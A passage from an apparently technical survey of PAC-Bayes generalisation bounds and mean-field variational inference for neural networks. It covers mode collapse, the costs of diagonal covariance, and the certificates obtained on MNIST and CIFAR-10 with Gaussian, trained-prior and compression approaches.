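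$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|T)$ averages over draws from $Q$ instead, so $Q$ pays for putting probability where the target has little. Missing a peak costs much less. At $\Delta=10$ the two directions rank the same two Gaussians in opposite order:

| Choice of $Q$ | $\mathrm{KL}(T\|Q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|T)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, covering both peaks: $N(5,26)$ | 0.94 nats | 3.7 nats |
| Narrow, on one peak: $N(0,1)$ | 24.3 nats | 0.69 nats |

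Variational inference minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|T)$ because it can sample from $Q$ but not from the posterior. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^*)$ that loosens the λ bound has the same direction.

When the peaks are close together, a Gaussian centred midway between them fits better than one on a single peak, because the trough between the peaks is shallow. At $\Delta=4$, the best midway Gaussian is 0.23 nats from the target, while a unit Gaussian on one peak is 0.63 nats away. At $\Delta=6$, the figures are 0.84 and 0.69. The two are equally close to the target at a separation of about 5.6.

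Gelberg and colleagues tested for the switch by starting $Q$ exactly on one peak and minimising the divergence by gradient descent. Up to a separation of about 5, $Q$ drifted to the midpoint and widened; beyond that it stayed where it was. The threshold changed in proportion to the standard deviation of the peaks, from 1.25 at a standard deviation of 0.25 to 10 at a standard deviation of 2, so the switch depends on the separation relative to the peaks' width. They probably saw the switch slightly before the tie because they started $Q$ on a peak. Just above 5, the midpoint is still the better solution, but a run that begins on a peak can get stuck on that peak.

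There is also a proof for mean-field distributions, in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025). It allows each weight's distribution under $Q$ to have any shape, including two peaks, as long as the weights are independent. Suppose the target has one peak where two weights are both low and another where both are high. If $Q$ gives each peak half its probability, each weight is low half the time. Since the weights are independent, a quarter of the draws have the first weight low and the second high, where the target has almost no probability. The best $Q$ therefore puts nearly all its probability on one peak. The argument needs peaks that differ in at least two weights, which is true of copies made by swapping two clearly different hidden units.

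If the peaks do not overlap and $Q$ lies entirely within peak $P_k$, which holds a share $\omega_k$ of the target's probability, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|T)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_k)-\log \omega_k .$$

The best $Q$ sits on the peak where this sum is smallest, which need not be the one with the most probability. If one peak holds 90% of the probability and another holds 10%, the best $Q$ sits on the smaller peak when it fits that peak's shape better by more than $\log 9\approx2.2$ nats. The sum is the same for all symmetric copies of a peak, so only the starting point determines which copy $Q$ ends up on. When the peaks are functionally distinct solutions, $Q$ may end up on a minority solution because it has a shape that a Gaussian fits better.

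### One mode out of K

Suppose the target $T$ has $K$ equal modes that do not overlap, and $Q$ matches one of them perfectly. Wherever $Q$ has any probability, its density is $K$ times the target's, so the log-ratio is $\log K$. Its average under $Q$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|T)$, is therefore also $\log K$.

The result is very different in total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and runs from 0 to 1. Here the event is "the weights lie in the mode that $Q$ covers", which has probability 1 under $Q$ and $1/K$ under the target, so the distance is $1-1/K$.

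With two modes, the total-variation distance is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.69 nats. With a million modes, the distance rises to 0.999999, close to its maximum of 1, but the divergence rises only to 13.8 nats. For the $600!$ orderings of a 600-unit layer, the divergence is still only 3,242 nats. If that layer sits between 784 inputs and ten outputs, the network has about 477,000 weights, so the divergence is less than 0.01 nats per weight.

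If the modes that $Q$ misses are symmetric copies of the one it covers, leaving them out changes no predictions, even though the total-variation distance is close to 1. If the modes compute different functions, the model average over $Q$ leaves out $K-1$ of them, and its predictions can be far from the Bayesian ones. The KL divergence is only $\log K$ nats in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether the missing modes affect predictions.

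### When copies are close enough to blur

Landing between two symmetric copies is worse than missing one of them, because the weights in between usually compute something else. Gelberg and colleagues demonstrated this on their two-weight network, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$, with 100 training points from $\alpha|x|$ for $x$ between −10 and 10. The fitted mean-field Gaussian sat between the two mirror-image peaks. They compared it with a symmetrised version of $Q$ that covers both copies. Over ten runs, the mean squared test errors were:

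| $\alpha$ | Mean-field Gaussian | Covering both copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.22 | 0.09 ± 0.19 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 ± 0.15 | 0.10 ± 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.12 ± 0.16 |

The symmetrised version has the lower average error each time, but the standard deviations are as large as the errors, so this is weak evidence.

The errors are also for a model average over 1,000 draws, which can be accurate even when the individual networks fit badly. Suppose $Q$ is centred at $(0,0)$ and both weights have standard deviation $s$. The average output is then $0.80\,s|x|$, so with $s=1.25\,\alpha$ the model average is exactly right. But the expected squared error of an individual network is $1.07\,\alpha^2x^2$, slightly worse than that of a network that always outputs zero. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of single draws, so it would reflect this error.

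Do real networks have copies this close together? Gelberg and colleagues argue that wide ones do, on the strength of their theorem that the nearest copy gets relatively closer as a layer widens. They prove it by packing. If all the copies were far apart, non-overlapping balls around them would not fit inside the larger ball that must contain them. For a layer of $h$ units in a network with $D$ weights, the argument guarantees a copy within

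$$\frac{2D}{\log(h!)}\,\|w\| .$$

With MNIST's 784 inputs and ten outputs, this is about $639\,\|w\|$ at width 30. But all copies have the same length, so no two can be more than $2\|w\|$ apart. The theorem improves on that trivial limit only for layers of more than $10^{345}$ units, so it gives no useful limit for MNIST.

A simpler argument, which averages over all pairs of units, gives a tighter bound. It shows that some swap moves the weight vector by at most $2\|w\|/\sqrt{h-1}$, which is $0.37\,\|w\|$ at width 30. But blurring depends on the distance between copies relative to the width of a peak, and $\|w\|$ is the wrong scale for that distance because it grows with the width of the layer. Each unit in the MNIST network has 795 weights. If two units have unrelated weights of typical size $\tau$, swapping them moves the vector by about $56\tau$ however wide the layer is. By the two-Gaussian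 rule, $Q$ would settle between the copies only if the posterior standard deviation of each weight were about ten times the typical weight. That is plausible for units that the data barely constrain, but not for the units that contribute most to the network's output.

The gains on MNIST were small. Accuracy rose from 88.38% to 88.41% at width 5, did not change at width 10, and rose from 95.43% to 95.55% at width 30, a difference of about 12 of the 10,000 test images. The gain at width 30 is several times the variation between runs, so it is probably real. The gain was also largest at the greatest width, as Gelberg and colleagues had predicted. It is less clear that blurring between copies is the cause.

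### The cost of a diagonal covariance

A mean-field Gaussian can fit a posterior poorly even when the posterior has a single, perfectly Gaussian peak. For two weights with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the best independent fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 1, because a wider $Q$ would put too much mass outside the narrow ridge. Its KL divergence from the target is 1.96 nats, about the same as from ignoring six out of seven equal modes. The divergences from further correlated pairs add up, so in a large network the total can far exceed $\log K$.

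Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, built a model in which correlation is the only problem. The output is the average of $d$ weights plus noise, and each weight has prior variance $d$, so the average has prior variance 1 for any $d$. The data constrain only the average, so raising one weight and lowering another by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged. The exact posterior is a single Gaussian with correlated weights.

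With $d=1{,}000$ and the ten observations of their example, the posterior variance of the output is 0.0058. An independent Gaussian can match this only by cutting the variance of every weight from 1,000 to 5.8, which puts it 2,074 nats from the posterior. The best independent Gaussian is only 76 nats away. It gives each weight a variance of 854, so its output variance is 0.85, close to the prior's, and this rises to 1 as $d$ grows. Kurle and colleagues call this a collapse to the prior, though in this linear model only the spread can collapse, because the best diagonal fit to a Gaussian always has the correct mean.

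Mean-field inference is often described as overconfident and often as underconfident, and the example also shows that both can be true. $Q$ understates the variance of each weight, which is 999 under the exact posterior, and greatly overstates the variance of the output. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is normal in Bayesian linear regression. If mean-field inference understates the predictive variance in some directions, it must overstate it in others, and it does so where the training data concentrate. For a test point from the same distribution as the training data, its expected predictive variance is higher than the exact one.

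Kurle and colleagues extend the analysis to other symmetries. They compare $Q$ with a mixture of all its transformed copies, which fits the data equally well but has a smaller KL divergence to the prior, and they call the difference in divergence the invariance gap. The gap is zero when $Q$ equals the prior, so it biases ordinary variational inference towards the prior and a worse fit. For reorderings of hidden units, however, the gap is at most the logarithm of the number of copies, or 3,242 nats for 600 units. A classifier that learned nothing about MNIST's 60,000 training images would lose at least 138,000 nats of log-likelihood, so this bias alone is far too weak to stop a 600-unit network from fitting the data.

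In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove that a complete collapse does happen in the limit of infinite width, under certain conditions. A linear network with $M$ hidden units shows why:

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^M w_{1,m}w_{2,m}\,x,$$

with a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. Suppose the average slope should be $\beta$. Independent weights can achieve this only by moving their means away from zero, and the cheapest way costs $\beta\sqrt M$ nats. If the two weights of each unit may be correlated, a correlation of $\beta/\sqrt M$ gives the same average slope at a total cost of about $\beta^2/2$. For $\beta=1$ and 10,000 units, that is 100 nats against half a nat. The cheaper distribution is still a single Gaussian centred at zero. It corrects only the average output, not the spread, but it shows that the number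 of modes has nothing to do with the extra cost.

The general proof has the same core and takes three steps:

1. For a mean-field Gaussian, the average prediction can differ from the prior's by at most a constant times $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\sqrt M$ in a network with one hidden layer. Deeper networks have a similar limit with higher powers of the KL.
2. The prior itself is an available choice of $Q$ with a KL of zero. The best $Q$ must beat it, so its KL cannot exceed the most that a better fit could gain, and that amount does not grow with width.
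3. The prediction is therefore forced back to the prior's as $M$ grows. With a Gaussian likelihood, the gain in fit then vanishes, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ falls to zero as well.

The exact posterior of the same network learns from the data even at infinite width. In an experiment with two data points, at −1 and +1, however, the mean-field prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero once the layer had more than 1,000 units.

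The theorem requires an odd activation function such as tanh. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which a ReLU network does not collapse, although the fit of their ReLU networks also got worse with width on every dataset they tried. The theorem's numerical limits are also loose. For one hidden layer, the guarantee requires a width much larger than the square of the number of examples, which is 3.6 billion for 60,000 examples. So the theorem shows a real tendency of mean-field Gaussians to ignore the data, but it does not predict that a network of ordinary size will ignore a large dataset.

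In practice, the optimiser may not reach the best mean-field Gaussian. Ryum and Kang trained wide ResNet20s with a published recipe in which the prior's standard deviation is 0.1 and the weights' standard deviations start at 0.01. The weights' standard deviations ended near 0.026. In two control runs at 16 times the standard network width, the final value was within 0.1% of the value produced by training on the KL term alone, without data. Training had fitted the means well enough to classify images, but the standard deviations reflected little more than their starting value and the length of training.

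### Uncertainty between clusters of data

The diagonal covariance also restricts which predictions a shallow network can make. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and independent Gaussian weights. Take two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a third input between them that is closer to the origin than either. They prove that the output variance at the third input is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. If the variance is low at two clusters of data placed this way, it must also be low in the gap between them, where there is no data.

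The reason lies mostly in the output layer. For fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is a sum of squared activations, each multiplied by the variance of one output weight. Each term is a convex function of the input, so the sum cannot peak in the middle. Correlations between output weights would add terms that can be negative, which would allow a peak. The limit applies to every mean-field Gaussian, so a better optimiser or prior cannot remove it.

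To check that the exact posterior behaves differently, Foong and colleagues sampled the weights of a network with 50 hidden units using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior density. They also did exact inference in the infinitely wide version of the network, which is a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions). The two methods agreed almost perfectly, and both were much less certain between the clusters than near them, while mean-field inference was about equally confident everywhere.

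In principle, the restriction disappears with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that such a network, if wide enough, can have any continuous mean and variance function. One hidden unit carries the desired mean. Another carries the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1. The other weights are almost fixed. But when they trained deeper networks by variational inference, the standard deviation between the clusters was still often ten times too small, and more layers did not help. Even when they started training from a $Q$ whose predictions had the right shape, maximising the ELBO destroyed that shape. The objective is therefore at least partly responsible, since training moved away from a good $Q$.

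The mistake can greatly increase test error when a model's own uncertainty is used to select its training data. On a dataset about ship engines, Foong and colleagues added 50 training points to each model, always picking the point where that model's uncertainty was highest. The Gaussian process ended with a test error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for points chosen at random. The mean-field network with one hidden layer ended at 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random points, and its selected points missed whole clusters near the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing points by uncertainty was about as good as choosing them at random.

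### The case that deep networks do not need more

Farquhar, Smith and Gal, in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that this matters much less in deep networks. Multiplying several matrices with independent entries produces a matrix with correlated entries, so depth can supply the correlations that $Q$ lacks. They show that in a linear network, three layers of weights are enough to correlate any pair of entries in the product matrix. For networks with two hidden layers and unlimited width, they prove that some mean-field distribution over the weights gives predictions arbitrarily close to the exact predictive distribution at each input, in shape as well as in mean and variance.

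Farquhar and colleagues also tested the fit in weight space. They sampled the posteriors of networks with about 1,000 weights and up to ten hidden layers, then fitted one Gaussian with full covariance and one with diagonal covariance to the samples. The diagonal fit was much worse in shallow networks, but the difference nearly vanished with depth. They kept only the samples from one dominant mode, because variational inference would find only one. The experiment therefore measures how much a diagonal covariance worsens the fit within one mode, but not the error from ignoring the other modes or from treating a curved peak as Gaussian.

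SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in ordinary training, and the Gaussian can be diagonal or include correlations between weights. On CIFAR-100, the two versions had indistinguishable log-likelihoods. On ImageNet, the diagonal version did not reduce a ResNet-152's accuracy (80.0%, against 79.1% for the correlated version), but it made the stated confidence less reliable. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.057 for the diagonal version and 0.028 for the correlated one, and a second architecture showed a similar twofold difference.

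These results are compatible with the critics' results because the two sides mostly measured different things. Farquhar and colleagues showed that good mean-field distributions exist for deep networks, that individual modes of small deep networks can be nearly diagonal, and that large networks with diagonal Gaussians classify well. Foong and colleagues compared predictions with those of the exact posterior under the same prior, on small regression problems, and found that training fails to find the good distributions. Coker and colleagues proved that the best mean-field Gaussian fails in a similar way in very wide networks. Neither side showed that a single Gaussian is close to the whole posterior over the weights.

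A good PAC-Bayes bound requires more than good predictions, because its complexity term, a KL divergence, measures distance from the prior in weight space. The constructions used to prove that mean-field networks are flexible make most of the weights almost deterministic, which makes this term large. Narrowing one weight's standard deviation to a thousandth of the prior's adds 6.4 nats, so doing it for 100,000 weights adds 640,000 nats. Farquhar and colleagues warn that their construction may have a very low ELBO, and the same KL term would make its PAC-Bayes certificate very weak.

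## Why do PAC-Bayes bounds for networks use one Gaussian all the same?

A PAC-Bayes bound remains valid even if $Q$ misses nearly all of the Bayesian posterior, so researchers can use a Gaussian for convenience. They have also had little reason to replace it, because the large improvements in risk certificates since 2017 have come from better priors and from compressing the network. Some of the tightest bounds even use a point mass as $Q$.

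### What a Gaussian makes easy

A certificate requires $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ and $\hat L(Q)$. If $P$ and $Q$ are both diagonal Gaussians, the KL divergence has an exact formula, a sum of one short expression per weight. A mixture of several Gaussians has no such formula. Neither does the Gibbs posterior, because its density contains the unknown constant $Z$.

Nobody can compute $\hat L(Q)$ exactly for a deep network, but independent draws give a reliable upper limit. If $m$ independent draws from $Q$ have an average training error of $\hat L_m$, then with probability at least $1-\delta'$

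$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_m\,\|\,\hat L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{m}.$$

Dziugaite and Roy (2017, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*) and later Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used 150,000 draws and $\delta'=0.01$. At an error rate of 2.7%, this puts the upper limit only 0.14 percentage points above the measured rate. The inequality behind this limit does not cover MCMC samples, because successive states of a chain are not independent and the chain approaches its target only gradually.

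Training $Q$ also requires gradients. A draw from a Gaussian with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ can be written as $w=\mu+\sigma\odot v$, where $v$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For a given $v$, the weights change smoothly with $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so backpropagation gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient with no more than about twice the usual computation. A draw from a mixture also involves picking a component, and that choice changes in jumps. The 0–1 loss also changes in jumps, so researchers train with the cross-entropy and certify the 0–1 error afterwards.

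Other single-peaked distributions share these advantages. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian. On MNIST, with the same training objective, the Laplace gave a convolutional network a certificate of 24.3%, compared with 21.7% for the Gaussian. With a prior trained on part of the data, the two certificates were almost equal.

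### From description lengths to error bounds

Dziugaite and Roy trace their approach to an algorithm that Hinton and van Camp published in 1993. It minimises the squared training error plus the KL divergence between a distribution over the weights and a prior. The motivation was the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Weights that tolerate noise need fewer digits, so a solution in a flat region has a shorter description. Hinton and van Camp trained networks with four hidden units on a few hundred examples and did not compute a bound on the error.

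In 2001, Langford and Caruana used a single diagonal Gaussian $Q$, centred on the trained weights, for networks with two hidden units. To set its variances, they changed one weight at a time and found the largest change that raised the training error by no more than, say, 1%. They then scaled all the variances by a common factor to keep the error of the random network, whose weights are drawn from $Q$, within a similar margin. The width of $Q$ therefore came from a sensitivity test, not a Bayesian posterior.

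When a large network has far more weights than training examples, changing any one weight usually has a negligible effect on the training error, so the test gives little information about which weights matter most.

### The bound of 2017

Dziugaite and Roy replaced the sensitivity test with gradient descent on the bound itself. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images, and proceeded as follows:

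1. Draw random initial weights $w_0$ and train the network in the usual way until its training error is close to zero.
2. Take $P=N(w_0,\sigma^2I)$ as the prior and $Q=N(w,\mathrm{diag}(s))$ as the weight distribution, with $w$ starting at the trained weights.
3. Adjust $w$, $s$ and $\sigma^2$ together over 200,000 gradient steps, with fresh noise at each step, to minimise the objective
$$\breve L(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+2\log\!\big(b\log\frac{c}{\sigma^2}\big)+\log\frac{\pi^2n}{6\delta}}{2(n-1)}},$$
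where $\breve L$ is the training loss with a smooth logistic loss in place of the 0–1 loss.
4. Estimate the 0–1 training error from 150,000 draws and compute the certificate with the tighter kl form.

The best prior variance $\sigma^2$ depends on the data, but the prior must not, so Dziugaite and Roy used a union bound. Like Langford and Caruana, they fixed a series of priors in advance, with variances $\sigma_j^2=c\,e^{-j/b}$ for $j=1,2,3,\dots$, where $b=100$ and $c=0.1$. They let the bound for the $j$-th prior fail with probability $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, and one can choose the best prior after training. The union bound adds about $2\log j$ nats to the complexity term. At $\sigma^2=e^{-6}$, where the optimisation started, $j$ is about 370 and the addition is about 12 nats, which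 is negligible next to a complexity term in the thousands.

Centring the prior on the random initial weights $w_0$ matters much more. This is legitimate because $w_0$ does not depend on the data. With $\sigma^2=e^{-6}$, a prior centred at zero would add roughly 118,000 nats to the complexity term even for a network that kept its 471,000 initial weights and so learned nothing. Centring on $w_0$ also favours one ordering of the hidden units, so if training mostly preserves that ordering, the prior is already near the symmetric copy that training reaches. Dziugaite and Roy report much better bounds with the prior centred on $w_0$ than at zero.

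The error rates below are for networks drawn from $Q$:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Training error | Held-out error | KL (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
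| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

For the first network, the complexity term, the KL, is only 0.011 nats per weight. It still accounts for nearly all of the looseness, since the certificate would be about 3.3% if the KL were zero. The largest network has five times as many weights as the first but only 1.7 times the KL. With random labels there is nothing to learn, and the KL rises to almost four nats per training image.

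Dziugaite and Roy interpreted the result as evidence that ordinary training ends in a wide region of good solutions. The trained weights stayed well inside the region that $Q$ covers. Relative to its spread, they were closer to its centre than any of 10,000 random draws from $Q$. Dziugaite and Roy also suggested tightening the bound by changing $Q$, for example by allowing correlated weights or accounting for symmetric copies, but most later work changed the prior instead.

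### Tighter bounds from trained priors

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) write in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that, for the complexity term to be small, the prior "must, in essence, predict the posterior", meaning $Q$. Even the best prior chosen without the data may not do this well enough, and they prove that for some learning methods a prior trained on part of the data gives a tighter bound.

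The simplest way to train a prior is to split the data. Since $P$ has to be independent only of the examples in the bound, one can train its centre on the first part and evaluate the bound on the remaining $n_2$ examples. In the form given in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021),

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L_2(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_1)+\log\frac{2\sqrt{n_2}}{\delta}}{n_2},$$

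where $P_1$ is the trained prior and $\hat L_2$ is the loss on the second part. $Q$ itself may use all the data. The cost is a smaller denominator.

In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy had avoided splitting the data. They trained the prior on the whole dataset with a method meant to be differentially private, meaning that changing one example barely affects the distribution of its output. If the method is private, the PAC-Bayes bound holds with a correction, but this method is private only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Their tightest error bound on MNIST was 21%, for a network with a 12% test error.

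Data splitting worked far better for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. On the full ten-class MNIST, the certificate for a network with two hidden layers of 600 units fell from 31.6% with a prior centred on random weights to 2.8% with a prior trained on half the data. For a convolutional network, it fell from 21.7% to 1.55%. Their tighter training objectives mattered less. With the prior centred on random weights, the best one improved the first network's certificate by 1.5 points over an objective like the one from 2017.

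Once the prior has been trained, fitting $Q$ changes very little. In the convolutional network, the complexity term fell from about 6,200 nats to about 3. The network at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 1.04%, the same as random draws from the finished $Q$.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, object that a bound whose prior is trained on part of the data amounts to testing a trained network on held-out data. A CIFAR-10 result from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues supports them. With 70% of the data used for the prior, a 15-layer network had a certificate of 16.7%, and the network at the centre of the prior had a test error of 14.9%. If the latter network made errors at the same rate on the 15,000 remaining images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a fixed predictor, would limit its true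 error to about 16.0% at the same confidence. This limit is slightly tighter than the certificate and doesn't require a $Q$.

Letting $Q$ learn more loosens the certificate. For a nine-layer network whose prior used half the data, one objective reduced the test error from 25.2% to 23.1%, with a certificate of 37.3%. Another kept $Q$ close to the prior and gave a certificate of 29.0%, but did not improve the test error. A trained prior therefore gives a valid and often tight certificate, but it explains little about why training on the first part of the data worked.

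### Tighter bounds from compression

Compression bounds use a prior that favours networks with short descriptions. Let $Q$ put all its probability on one network $h$, and let the prior probability of a network halve with every extra bit in its compressed file. For a file of $\ell$ bits,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\log\frac1{P(h)}\le\ell\log2+2\log\ell .$$

The second term accounts for marking where the file ends. Each bit adds 0.69 nats to the complexity term, which therefore depends on the size of the file, not on the number of weights.

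In 2019 Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to networks they had shrunk by deleting weights and rounding the rest. Their certificates were 46% on MNIST and 96.5% on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues compressed much further. They set $w=w_0+Au$, where $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and trained only the short vector $u$. They then rounded its entries to a few learned values and encoded the result using fewer bits for common values. The MNIST network fitted into 0.38 kilobytes, or about 2,100 nats, and its certificate was 11.6%. On CIFAR-10 they obtained a certificate of 58.2% without using any data for the prior.

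A point mass approximates a continuous posterior worse than any Gaussian does, since its KL divergence from the posterior is infinite. Yet the compression bounds are tighter than the Gaussian bounds with random priors, so their advantage must come from the prior and the restricted set of networks. Spreading $Q$ out would still help a little. If 1,000 equally short files gave equally good networks, dividing the probability evenly among them would reduce the KL divergence from the prior by $\log 1{,}000\approx6.9$ nats.

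Lotfi and colleagues note in their paper on the marginal likelihood that severe compression improves PAC-Bayes bounds but makes the networks generalise worse.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Work on the single Gaussian has continued. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, kept the diagonal Gaussian and the random prior and improved the training objective. Writing $K$ for the right-hand side of the kl bound, they prove that

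$$L(Q)\le\hat L(Q)+K+\sqrt{2\hat L(Q)K}.$$

For a training error of 5% and $K=0.1$, this gives 25%, while the exact kl form gives 20.6%. They also show how to follow the gradient of the kl form directly, and how to adjust it so that training with the cross-entropy targets the 0–1 certificate.

On MNIST, their version of the older objective gave 42.5%, and the new methods reduced this to 32.5%. After they tuned the weight on the KL term, the old and new objectives all gave 31.5%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had reported almost the same figure years earlier for a network with the same layer sizes. Better optimisation may therefore bring little further improvement for this combination of $Q$ and prior.

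On CIFAR-10, García-Pérez and colleagues' best certificate was 73.8%, for a network with fewer than 10,000 weights. In larger networks, $Q$ collapsed to the prior and the bound was vacuous. They call these the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but the 58.2% bound from compression is three years older and also uses a data-free prior.

| Source | $Q$ | Prior | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
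|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Diagonal Gaussian | Random centre | 21.7% | 89.9% |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | Diagonal Gaussian | Random centre | 31.5% | 73.8% |
| Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues | One compressed network | Short files | 11.6% | 58.2% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Diagonal Gaussian | Trained on part of the data | 1.55% | 16.7% |
| Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues | One compressed network | Short files, trained start | 1.4% | 16.6% |

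The architectures differ between rows, and the 89.9% is a figure that Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed with the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply compression to language models in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They certify models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. They freeze a pretrained judge with up to 8 billion weights and train a tiny add-on. The smallest add-on for a 32-layer model takes 80 bits: two for each layer and 16 for a shared scale. Including the overhead for marking its length, the complexity term is about 63 nats.

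On a dataset of about 300,000 examples, the certificates for the most compact type of add-on were between 16.9% and 22.6%. LoRA, a standard and much larger kind of add-on, had a test error 2.1 to 6.7 points lower, but its bounds were vacuous. Some certificates were non-vacuous with only 792 examples. Because $Q$ is a point mass, the certificates apply to the single judge that an operator would deploy, not to a random draw. They cover only what the add-on learns, and they require the frozen model to be independent of the certification data.

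### Does $Q$ have to resemble the posterior?

In their paper on the marginal likelihood, Lotfi and colleagues complain that state-of-the-art bounds use distributions "wildly divergent from the Bayesian posterior". The standard $Q$ is a single Gaussian, while the true posterior has many modes, and they think nobody even tries to make $Q$ approximate it. They argue that the formal link between PAC-Bayes bounds and the marginal likelihood requires $Q$ to be the Bayesian posterior, so a tight bound for some other $Q$ gives little reason to trust the marginal likelihood. They do not claim that this mismatch invalidates the bounds.

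Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already explained that the "posterior" in a PAC-Bayes bound can be any distribution. No likelihood has to connect it to the prior, so there is in general no true PAC-Bayes posterior for it to approximate. A single Gaussian therefore gives a valid bound, but the λ bound is looser the further the Gaussian is from the Gibbs posterior $Q^*$.

Some PAC-Bayes work does attempt to approximate the posterior. Minimising $n\lambda\hat L(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ over Gaussians is the same as finding the Gaussian closest in KL divergence to $Q^*$, the minimiser over all distributions. Dziugaite and Roy's objective contains a square root, but because the root is concave, the objective's minimiser also minimises the linear objective obtained by replacing the root with its tangent at that point. For their first network, the tangent corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.87$. Their logistic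 loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by $\log2$, so the target is a Bayesian posterior with the likelihood raised to the power $0.87/0.69\approx1.25$. They were in effect doing variational inference on a slightly sharpened posterior, with a prior centred on the initial weights.

The target can also be far from the Bayesian posterior. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues divide the cross-entropy by 11.5 to keep it between 0 and 1. For their fully connected network with the random prior, the same calculation gives a likelihood raised to the power of only 0.08. When they trained that network with an objective adapted from variational inference, which put more weight on fitting the data, the test error of random draws from $Q$ fell from 9.2% to 2.9%. However, the complexity term was five times larger, and the certificate rose from 31.6% to 55.2%. A $Q$ that predicts better can therefore have a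 much worse bound. Moving $Q$ towards the Bayesian posterior tightens the bound only to the extent that it also moves $Q$ towards $Q^*$.

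## How much tighter could a bound become by covering more modes?

A weight distribution that covers $K$ equally good modes instead of one lowers the complexity term by at most $\log K$ nats. For ten functionally distinct solutions, that is 2.3 nats, far too little to noticeably change a risk certificate. For the $600!$ orderings of a hidden layer's 600 units, it is 3,242 nats, which would be a large reduction. But a bound can achieve that reduction only if its prior gives every ordering the same density, and the prior used in the 2017 bound does not.

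### What a mixture does to each term

Take $K$ weight distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_K$ and mix them in equal shares, so that drawing from $Q$ means picking a component at random and then drawing the weights from it:

$$Q=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K Q_k .$$

The empirical error of $Q$ is the average of its components' empirical errors, $\hat L(Q)=\frac1K\sum_k\hat L(Q_k)$, and the same holds for the true error. Mixing equally good components therefore does not change the empirical error term in the bound.

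The KL divergence behaves differently. For weights drawn from $Q_k$, split the log-ratio in two:

$$\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}=\log\frac{q_k(w)}{p(w)}-\log\frac{q_k(w)}{q(w)} .$$

Averaging over draws from $Q_k$, and then over $k$, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathrm{KL}(Q_k\|P)-I,\qquad I=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\mathrm{KL}(Q_k\|Q).$$

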